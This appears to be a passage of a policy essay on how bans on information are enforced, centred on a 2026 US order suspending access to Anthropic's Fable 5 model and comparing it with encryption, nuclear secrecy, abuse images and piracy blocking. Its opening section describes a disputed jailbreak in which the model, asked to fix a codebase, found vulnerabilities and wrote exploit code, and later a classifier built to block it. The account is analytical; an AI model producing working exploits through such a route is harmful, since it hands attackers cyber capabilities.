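The two sides gave different accounts of the jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said that it could make a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities.

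In one case, Fable had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, and it says all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, denying Fable to Chinese intelligence officers would have done little to keep this technique from them.

The company ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and the government has not published an assessment that contradicts them. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he identified Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such evaluations. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since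 tested the old and new safeguards and consider both extraordinarily strong.

The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view of this jailbreak. It does not settle whether Fable was safe to release, because Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

### How the models came back

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. Its 26 June letter exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, the listed organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public could not use the safer version. This makes sense if the government trusted the listed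 users more than the safeguards.

The letter of 30 June withdrew the licence requirement for both models and recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce may reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". The law firm, which represented Legion in its lawsuit, complains that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

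Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions in July, even though the formal control had ended, and Anthropic was still consulting the government about who else could have it.

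The letter also affected companies that had not received one. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and the order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". After June, a company that declined to join the voluntary framework had to consider that it might receive a letter.

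The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Lutnick had created a ban for one company's products. No general ban existed for other companies to violate, so this was not selective enforcement in the usual sense. Some commentators suspected a political motive, because the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Kessler also confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the letter, though he said the law did not require such a review.

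### Whether access is an export

The letter assumed that an American company exports an AI model when it lets a foreigner use it. This is doubtful, because the foreigner receives an answer while the model stays on the company's servers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might be trying to control.

Model weights fit most easily into export law because they are the technology itself, but ordinary customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly, since showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export, as it did under the encryption rules.

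The models' answers might also count as controlled technology. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, regardless of what users asked for, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help to make.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown argues that the bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had this power. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

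Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model starts to resemble a transfer of technology if enough of it lets a rival copy the model's abilities. Rivals can do this through distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy to ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export of this kind. The analogy would be weaker if distillation were much easier than reconstructing source code. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories use distillation to extract its models' abilities.

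Even if access can be an export, the military intelligence rule applies to users in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick used it to restrict users from every country. Tech Policy Press adds that Congress and Commerce designed export law for separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas a hosted model is continuously available to anyone with an account. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have to check all of them before they could type a question, the way an exporter can check a buyer before shipping a machine tool.

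No court has resolved these legal questions. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority but dropped the case once its Canadian staff could use Fable again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Both companies cared more about restoring access than about getting a ruling, so the government kept the power without a judge reviewing it.

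### Switching off a hosted model and recalling published weights

The June order took effect within hours because every user depended on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

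No government could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 the way Anthropic withdrew Fable. China could have ordered Z.ai to delete the official copy, and the United States could have pressured American hosts. But a company that had already downloaded the weights could have kept using them without knowing about the order.

Safety fixes are also easier to enforce on a hosted model than on published weights. Anthropic could apply its new classifier to all use of Fable at once. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in published weights, the developer can release a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it, and people who want the dangerous behaviour have a reason to keep the old one.

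Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the shutdown pushed foreign customers towards models that nobody can withdraw. They say three models were released in response to the shutdown: GLM-5.2, an open model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, and a model from the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised it as free of export control risk. But Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before 12 June, so the order could have affected only the release's timing and marketing. Chinese open-weight models had gained most of their popularity before the order. Their share of traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026. The Chinese share of all AI use is lower, because OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

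The political damage is easier to see. At that month's G7 summit, French President Macron warned President Trump that the ability to cut off access overnight would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. The American defence software contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models so they could control their own fate.

### The American debate over Chinese open weights

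Some American politicians had wanted to ban Chinese models since DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published a powerful one in January 2025. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that month to prohibit the import of AI technology from China. Critics pointed out that the bill could make downloading DeepSeek's weights punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Texas banned DeepSeek from state employees' devices, and parts of the Commerce Department did the same for their staff. These rules don't stop anyone else from using the models.

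The industry had no common position on Chinese models. In March 2025 OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled and suggested that the United States and its closest allies prohibit Chinese models that posed security risks. A ban would also have removed some of OpenAI's cheapest competitors, but other American companies were building products on Chinese models and would have had to replace them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish open models and asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

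No general ban on Chinese models had followed by July 2026. That month, a National Law Review guide for companies treated the models as lawful to use but legally risky. For example, a company whose business falls under American export controls could violate them in its dealings with a Chinese developer. By then, Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads and were the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. Singapore's national model and one from the United Arab Emirates also build on Qwen. Anyone drafting a ban would therefore have to decide whether it covers a model that an American or an ally has built on Chinese weights.

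In May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Supporters of a ban can cite these evaluations as evidence that Chinese models are now good enough to be dangerous. Opponents can cite them to argue that a ban would deprive Americans of useful models while everyone else, including hostile governments, kept them.

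### China's draft controls

The Chinese government may restrict its companies' model weights before the American government does. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce, with the Ministry of Science and Technology, proposed 40 additions to its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Many of the additions concern AI. The ministry took comments until 15 November.

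ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, analysed the draft in detail. It would require a licence to export the core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose values are its weights.
- The model is among the top ten in the world on a measure such as overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it.

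The first test uses the same threshold as the American Diffusion Rule. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it, since the largest had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models passed the second test: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8.

The first two tests give different results because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts. Such a model is very large, but only a small part of it works on each piece of text. One of the two Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its name indicates that about 95 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

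operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text, typically a little shorter than a word. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. With the same amount of text, the newer model would need 6 × (95 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 2 × 10^25 operations. It would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. A compute threshold alone would therefore miss some of China's largest models. The parameter test catches them, but a developer can avoid it by stopping just short of two trillion.

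The top-ten test is harder to avoid, but it is also harder to apply because the draft does not name an organisation to do the ranking, and rankings often disagree. A model could fall under the controls because it came tenth on one narrow measure. Its developer may not learn this until outsiders have tested the model, which usually happens after publication if the model is open-weight.

The technology controlled under the draft includes weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and methods of making training and use more efficient, all of which a developer could hand over. ChinaTalk's list of controlled items does not include a foreign customer's use of a hosted model, which was the main target of the American letter of June.

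The Ministry of Commerce also said that the controls would not cover technology already public through open weights or technical literature, which officials could not recall. But the exclusion gives developers a reason to publish models above the thresholds before the rules become final, so the draft rules could increase the number of powerful open models in the short run.

From 16 October, before the final rules were in place, companies had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies beforehand, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue. The duty applies to companies that sell a technology abroad, license it to a foreigner, or transfer ownership or control of it to a foreign entity. This last kind of transfer resembles Meta's deal for Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus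 in December 2025, and a Chinese security review later reversed the deal.

It is less clear whether a company must register before it posts weights for anyone to download. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. If so, the government would learn of a release while it could still stop it, giving it a form of source control even before the licensing rules took effect.

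The Chinese government has competing interests. Open weights have won Chinese companies users and trust abroad, but they also give foreign rivals much of the companies' technology for free. The published thresholds don't show how often officials would refuse a licence. The rules would amount to a broad ban on publishing China's best models if officials refused most open releases, but would mostly just give officials information if they approved nearly all of them.

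### Control further upstream

The American rule of 15 November 2026 deals with chips, which developers need to produce the weights they might later publish. Existing rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent remote access to the same chips in data centres in other countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, says the new rule is meant to keep companies from getting around the existing restrictions this way.

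The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was meant to close part of the same gap. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed some cloud services for Chinese developers would lead to the illegal export of a trained model. That restriction lapsed in practice when BIS stopped enforcing the rule.

The new rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips abroad if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip in 2023, scores nearly 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them.

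This is low compared with what a leading model needs. At 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit calculations, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations and about two years to match the largest Chinese training runs so far. A Chinese company could try to rent smaller amounts in several places, but the rule adds together data centres that are linked to share work as a unified whole. Training one large model across data centres without such links would be difficult.

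The rule makes private companies do much of the detection. If a foreign data centre will not or cannot say enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Data centres can also be liable, even if they did not import the chips. Those already providing significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence to continue. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. It also requires a licence to send certain chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

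The rule's legal basis raises the same question as the June letter. BIS used to say that providing computing power was a service outside the export rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. The government has a stronger legal case here in one respect, because the rule attaches conditions to chips that physically leave the United States or are otherwise subject to US export rules, whereas Fable's weights never left Anthropic's or its partners' servers.

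Limits on chips can only make the next model slower or more expensive to train. They cannot affect weights that are already public or chips that Chinese companies already have in China. ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as short of computing power, which suggests that the earlier chip controls had some effect. Graylin and Rosenwasser object that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. Both can be true, because nobody knows how quickly the gap would have closed without the controls.

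The rule will also require more investigation than the June letter did. Commerce could tell almost immediately whether Anthropic had obeyed the letter, but to enforce the rule it will have to find out who is renting chips in data centres across many countries, sometimes through intermediaries. In July BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The bureau had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

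## What determines how a ban is enforced

The American government got Fable 5 taken offline within hours, whereas British police have left most owners of *The Anarchist Cookbook* alone for decades. Of the ten factors that could plausibly explain such differences, the presence of a chokepoint fits the outcomes best. A chokepoint is a point that most distribution must pass through and that few actors control. Officials who have a chokepoint do not always use it, so their aims also matter.

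### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, asked why governments enforce some laws so much more than others. He assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from obeying it. In the simplest version, they compare their gain with

expected penalty = probability of a sanction × size of the sanction.

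To someone indifferent to risk, a 1% chance of a $50,000 fine is as bad as a 50% chance of a $1,000 fine, since both have an expected cost of $500. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought the probability of punishment mattered more than its severity. The risk people perceive also matters, as Tyler (2024) emphasises in *Perceptual Deterrence*, and they may perceive it wrongly.

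Becker measured the probability of punishment as the share of offences that end in a conviction. For bans on information, it makes more sense to count every kind of sanction. A weapons physicist who talks to a reporter can lose his clearance and his career, even if prosecutors would never charge him.

Keeping the probability constant gets more expensive as violations increase, because twice as many offences require twice as many convictions. Becker therefore asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished". His answer depends on the net damage from offences, which he wrote as

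D(O) = H(O) − G(O),

where O is the number of offences, H the harm they cause and G the gain to the offenders. Since enforcement is costly, the best number of offences is usually above zero, as Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains. The gains matter a great deal for bans on information. Banks and online shops gained so much from strong encryption that stopping one more export could easily have cost society more than it saved.

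This theory describes how much a government *should* enforce. It predicts what officials do only if they weigh costs and benefits for society as a whole, and officials who leak to reporters presumably have other motives.

### Ten factors and what each predicts

Most of the factors below affect either the probability of a sanction or the resources needed to impose one. The last two also affect whether officials want to impose one.

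- Ease of detection is how cheaply authorities can find a violation. If they can also trace the violator, one should expect sanctions in most cases. If they can't, one should expect them to remove material without prosecuting many people.
- The number of holders is how many people have the material and could pass it on. Source control can come close to full enforcement against a few known holders, but police have to choose among thousands.
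- A chokepoint lets authorities stop most distribution by dealing with a few firms. It predicts thorough enforcement there and leakage elsewhere.
- Recall means withdrawing the material after its release. Where this is impossible, authorities should put their effort into stopping publication, and later prosecutions will mostly serve as examples.
- The share of legitimate uses is the proportion of users who do no harm. A high share predicts exemptions, easy licences or toleration.
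- Foreign supply is what people can get from places the law does not reach. It predicts pressure to repeal the ban, especially from domestic firms that are losing sales.
- Legal limits are constitutional or statutory rules that restrict what officials may do. They predict narrower bans, and cases that officials drop to avoid losing.
- Enforcement capacity is the number of violations that investigators, prosecutors and courts can deal with. Too little of it predicts selective enforcement.
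- Agreement that the material is harmful predicts cooperation from companies, witnesses and juries.
- The enforcer's own interest in violations is whatever officials gain when people break the law. It predicts a tolerated zone.

A review of wildlife protection, *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement*, gives a similar but shorter list: limited resources, the difficulty of detection, political will and offenders' ingenuity. Because poaching has little in common with publishing, the overlap is weak evidence that these factors affect enforcement of many kinds of bans.

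How widely people agree that conduct is harmful is separate from how serious the harm is. Huckfeldt (1989) argues that public resistance distinguishes an unpopular law, however grave or trivial the conduct. Holland (2020), in *Coercion Gaps*, points out that people may support a law's aim but object when the state fines or jails someone for breaking it. For example, a jury acquitted Josh Walker even though its members presumably did not approve of bomb-making.

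Politicians can win votes by openly leaving violators alone, so the enforcer's interest need not involve bribes or secret favours. In a survey experiment that Holland ran in Bogotá, 60% of poor voters thought a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, compared with 25% for one who planned to enforce it. In a rough parallel from American gun politics, the Trump administration settled with Defense Distributed in 2018 even though the government had been winning in court.

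### How violations overwhelm a fixed capacity

An agency cannot simply choose Becker's probability of punishment. If it can impose only a certain number of sanctions a year, each additional violation lowers the risk for all the other violators. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, show that the same law and the same staff can then produce two stable outcomes, one with few violations and one with many. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, likewise find that multiple outcomes arise naturally when an agency must fix its resources in advance.

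As an invented example, suppose an agency can impose 100 sanctions a year. Each costs the violator the equivalent of $20,000, and a typical person would gain $5,000 by breaking the ban.

With 200 violations a year, the probability of a sanction is 50% and the expected penalty is $10,000. The typical person is better off obeying, so the remaining violations must come from people who would gain more than $10,000 or who misjudge the risk. With 10,000 violations a year, the probability is 1% and the expected penalty is $200. The typical person then breaks the ban, which keeps the number of violations high.

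The break-even point is 400 violations, because 100/400 × $20,000 = $5,000. Typical people obey the ban while violations stay below that number, but once violations exceed it, they start violating the ban too, which further lowers the risk of being sanctioned. To deter the typical person when there are already 10,000 violations, the agency would have to impose 2,500 sanctions a year instead of 100, or make each one cost $500,000. But if something briefly pushed violations below 400, the original 100 sanctions would be enough to keep them there.

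An agency can sometimes end widespread violation without more staff. Kleiman's 2009 blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying the rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of paying $15. The expected cost of $7.50 is less than the $10 cost of obeying, so both break it. Suppose the enforcer then announces that Al will pay if both offend. Al would now be certain to pay if he broke the rule, so he obeys. Bob would then be the only offender and certain to pay, so he obeys too, and the enforcer punishes nobody. Kleiman cites a probation programme and a drug crackdown as evidence that this can work in practice.

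Something similar may have happened among AI developers in June 2026, when OpenAI limited a release after the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, possibly to avoid receiving the next one. But there were only a few developers, and the government knew how to contact all of them. The AACS licensing body, by contrast, could hardly have announced which of Digg's many users it would sue first. The threat also has to reach the people it is meant for, and the systematic review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* compares deterrence to advertising in this respect.

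Better detection does not help much if capacity stays the same, and it can even hurt. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), a theoretical article about retaliation against attackers, finds that detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence when the attackers are hard to identify.

Kleiman and Kilmer's model fits bans on information imperfectly in two ways. The first is that a file keeps circulating after the person who posted it has stopped, whereas a thief who stops stealing does no further damage. A crackdown can reduce new violations without reducing the supply of copies, so timing matters more than it does for most crimes. Within days of the Liberator pistol's files being posted, it was too late to stop them from circulating. Even for illicit tobacco, *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman, 2016) concludes that enforcement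 has more effect before a market has grown.

The other difference, which helps the enforcer, is that removal, unlike investigation, is not limited by a fixed capacity. Software that matches hashes can check another million uploads at little extra cost.

### Enforcement through intermediaries

If the state cannot reach most violators, it can lean on firms that the violators need. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied laws that penalise private parties who could disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. According to Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, Kraakman set four conditions for imposing such a duty:

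- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers would deter it.
- The intermediaries lack sufficient reasons of their own to prevent it.
- They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
- The law can get them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, such as the Americans who lost access to Fable.

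Large platforms meet most of these conditions for known abuse images. Many uploaders are abroad or hard to trace, and matching uploads against known images takes little computation. The third condition holds less well, because offenders can move to encrypted services. It holds even less well for published model weights, because if one host deletes the files, a user may find another host or may already have a copy.

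Kraakman distinguished three roles for intermediaries, and bans on information now use all of them. A "whistleblower" reports suspected wrongdoing, as platforms do when they report to the CyberTipline. A "bouncer" turns customers away on some simple ground. The American chip rule of November 2026 gives foreign data centres roughly this role by requiring them to find out where their customers are headquartered. A "chaperone" has a continuing relationship with its clients and watches what they do. Anthropic became something like a chaperone when it trained a classifier to screen requests to Fable.

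Zittrain's history of music piracy illustrates how a ban becomes harder to enforce when distribution no longer depends on an intermediary. Napster let people swap songs through a central service, and it shut down after record companies sued. In March 2000 an America Online subsidiary released Gnutella, which let users' computers find each other's files directly. America Online withdrew it the next day, but within a week other programmers had worked out how it functioned and released their own versions. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company with a similar program, for encouraging infringement. Grokster closed, but its users could keep trading music with the software they already had.

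Zittrain expected regulators to ask programmers to write software that could be recalled or changed after installation. Developers of hosted AI models can already withdraw or change them, though no one asked for this ability, because they kept the weights on their own servers for commercial reasons.

Critics object to making intermediaries responsible for enforcement. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), which concerns corporate wrongdoing, argues that such duties make sense only if they deter violations at lower cost than direct liability, and that this is very hard to show. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that firms with enforcement duties may gain unaccountable power. These objections are strongest where police could reach the violators directly. They have less force against matching known abuse images, because police would otherwise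 have to investigate millions of reports one at a time.

### The cases compared

In the table below, "yes" means that a condition favours enforcement. The column on abuse images covers known images on large platforms, and the one on nuclear designs covers secrets held by insiders. "Manuals" covers manuals in Britain, "leaks" covers leaks by senior American officials, and "lock-breaking tools" covers programs subject to section 1201. The encryption column covers the period before 2000, and the last column covers models after publication.

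| Condition | Abuse images | Manuals | Leaks | Lock-breaking tools | Nuclear designs | Encryption software | Gun files | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Few holders | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chokepoint | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
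| Recall possible | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Few legitimate uses | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Little foreign supply | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Few legal limits | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Enough capacity | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
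| Agreement on harm | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Enforcers gain nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Result | Near-full removal | Selective prosecution | Mostly tolerated | Mostly tolerated | Strict on insiders | Firms obeyed; ban eased in 2000 | Main publisher obeys | Order obeyed in hours | No general American ban |

The chokepoint row matches the results best, with a clear "yes" for abuse images, nuclear designs and hosted models, the cases where authorities got closest to what they wanted. A small number of holders would explain the results for nuclear designs and hosted models, but not for abuse images. Agreement on harm would explain the results for abuse images and nuclear designs, but not for hosted models, where experts disputed whether the danger was real.

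Foreign supply alone explains little of the difference in how strictly bans are enforced, because people could get nearly all of this material from abroad, including the abuse images that platforms remove thoroughly. Ease of detection does not explain the difference well either, since officials tolerate leaks that anyone can read in the newspaper.

The match is imperfect evidence, because someone who already knows how a ban turned out can easily see a chokepoint wherever enforcement succeeded. Comparing pairs of cases that are alike in most respects is a somewhat better test.

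### Hosted and open-weight models

Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 were both capable general-purpose models released in June 2026. Both had many legitimate uses, and the American government's legal power over either was doubtful. They differed in how many parties held them, whether there was a chokepoint, and whether they could be recalled. Only Fable's developer could still switch its model off after release.

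Nationality may explain part of the difference, since Fable's developer is American and GLM-5.2's is Chinese, but it cannot explain all of it. If an American company had published Fable's weights, Commerce could have threatened the company but could not have retrieved the copies. Napster and Gnutella differed in much the same way, and both were American.

Comparing hosted models with published ones cannot separate the effects of the three factors, because a hosted model has all three and a published model has none in full. After release, the ability to recall what was released is probably the most important factor. Nuclear insiders, like providers of hosted models, are few and work at a chokepoint, but nobody can withdraw what they have disclosed.

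The comparison also explains only what a government can do once it decides to act, not why Commerce acted against one developer alone.

### Abuse images and terrorist manuals

British law punishes people for possessing abuse images or terrorist manuals, without proof that they meant to hurt anyone. Many people hold digital copies of both, foreign sources supply plenty more, and nobody can recall private copies. Yet platforms routinely remove known abuse images, while *The Anarchist Cookbook* stayed on open sale.

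Platforms could use hashes to detect known manuals just as they detect known abuse images, but a match would be weaker evidence of a crime. Someone who uploads a known abuse image has almost certainly committed a crime, whatever the purpose, while someone with a manual may be a journalist or a student with a reasonable excuse. If one holder in 20 had no good excuse, police would have to investigate 19 people who did have one for each violator they found.

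A high share of legitimate uses therefore means that each sanction does more harm to legitimate users, even when violations are easy to detect. It also weakens agreement that the material is harmful. Companies volunteer to search for abuse images partly because hardly any customer will complain, whereas a bookshop that dropped every book containing explosives recipes would be accused of censorship. We can't tell from these two cases whether legitimate uses or agreement on harm matters more, since people disagree about explosives manuals largely because many readers are harmless.

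Legal limits are a poor explanation here, because British law would let prosecutors charge many more owners of the *Cookbook* than they do.

### Nuclear designs and encryption software

Nuclear designs and encryption both began as government secrets, and American officials defended both bans on national security grounds. Both faced First Amendment challenges, but no higher court permanently struck down either one. Congress has kept the nuclear secrecy law, while the government dropped most encryption controls in 2000.

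The rules on bomb designs and encryption differ most obviously in private demand. Almost no company outside the weapons programme needs a bomb design. In Becker's terms, the gains from breaking the encryption rules were large and growing, so the rules became steadily more expensive to enforce.

Foreign supply seems to have worked through this demand, as the survival of New Jersey's ban on gun files also suggests.

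The chokepoint is a better explanation than the size of the potential harm for why the government enforces the Atomic Energy Act so unevenly. Officials control insiders' clearances and jobs but have no similar power over outsiders, even though a good hydrogen bomb design would be as dangerous in an outsider's book as in an insider's. The size of the harm probably does explain why no politician campaigns to repeal the Act, since a hydrogen bomb can destroy a city.

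### Constraint or choice

Scholars have traditionally attributed weak enforcement to corruption or a lack of state capacity. Dewey, Woll and Ronconi (2021), in *The Political Economy of Law Enforcement*, think this overlooks how often officials choose not to enforce the law. They point out that state capacity should change slowly, so sharp swings in enforcement suggest a change in officials' willingness to enforce the law.

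By this test, choice mattered a great deal in several cases. The Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule under a new administration, although the small number of holders made enforcement easier. The State Department changed its position on gun files in 2018, and the Justice Department became willing to subpoena reporters. Both shifts also followed changes of administration, with no comparable change in the technology.

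The test can mislead, because capacity sometimes changes quickly too, as it did when leakers became easier to trace.

A more careful method is to follow cases through the bureaucracy and see where they stop. Bozçağa and Holland (2018), in *Enforcement Process Tracing*, did this for squatting in Colombia and building permits in Turkey, and compared the results with what statistical distributions would lead one to expect. Something similar is possible here, though much more roughly:

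- Most reports of abuse images reach the police and then wait, because there are too many to investigate. This points to constraint.
- Most leak cases stop at the agency that suffered the leak, which seldom punishes anyone itself either. This points to choice.
- Enforcement of the Diffusion Rule stopped before the first case, which is choice in its plainest form.
- Copies of PGP and the Liberator were beyond reach before officials wrote their first letter. No amount of will would have changed that.

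Limits on what the authorities can do explain most of what happens to copies after publication, while the authorities' choices explain more of what happens to people and firms they can already identify, including most AI developers. The limits are themselves partly chosen, since a legislature decides how many investigators to pay for. Cases where officials lacked both the means and the desire to enforce a ban are hard to classify.

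### Weaknesses of the comparison

There are more factors than the nine cases in the table, so no statistical method could separate the factors' effects. The factors are also correlated. For example, people tend to agree that material with few legitimate uses is harmful, and a model with few holders usually has a chokepoint.

Some export letters and patent secrecy orders are not public, and a programmer who never posts a file for fear of prosecution leaves no record. The table may therefore make some bans look weaker than they were, most likely those on encryption and patentable inventions, which worked largely because firms and inventors quietly complied.

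Well-known cases also overrepresent failed enforcement. *The Progressive*, Phil Zimmermann and Josh Walker are well known because the government failed to stop or convict them. Someone who promptly deleted a program after receiving a warning letter is unlikely to appear in a history of encryption. A fairer sample would draw on an agency's complete records, such as every warning it sent in a given year, contested or not.

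## What partial enforcement achieves and costs

A ban that many people break can still keep the material from many more. Studies of film piracy and of internet censorship in China found that barriers anyone could get around still changed what ordinary people did. These studies are much weaker evidence about the few people who might use information to cause a catastrophe. Weak enforcement also does harm, because it discourages lawful work and lets officials choose whom to punish.

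### Blocking one piracy site and blocking many

British courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites in waves of very different sizes, which allows a comparison of weak and stronger enforcement in the same country. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three of these waves. The first covered only The Pirate Bay, then Britain's most popular piracy site. The blocks left the films online, and users could still reach them by switching to another site, finding a copy of the blocked site at a new address, or using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country.

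The data came from volunteers who let a company record the websites they visited. The blocks applied to nearly everyone at once, which left no unaffected control group, so the researchers compared people by how often they had visited the blocked sites beforehand. If the blocks had an effect, heavy users of those sites should have changed their habits more than light users.

| Sites blocked | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid legal sites |
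|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Rose for torrent sites | Rose | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fell for cyberlockers, with no fall for torrent sites | Rose | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Fell | No clear change | Up 7% to 12% |

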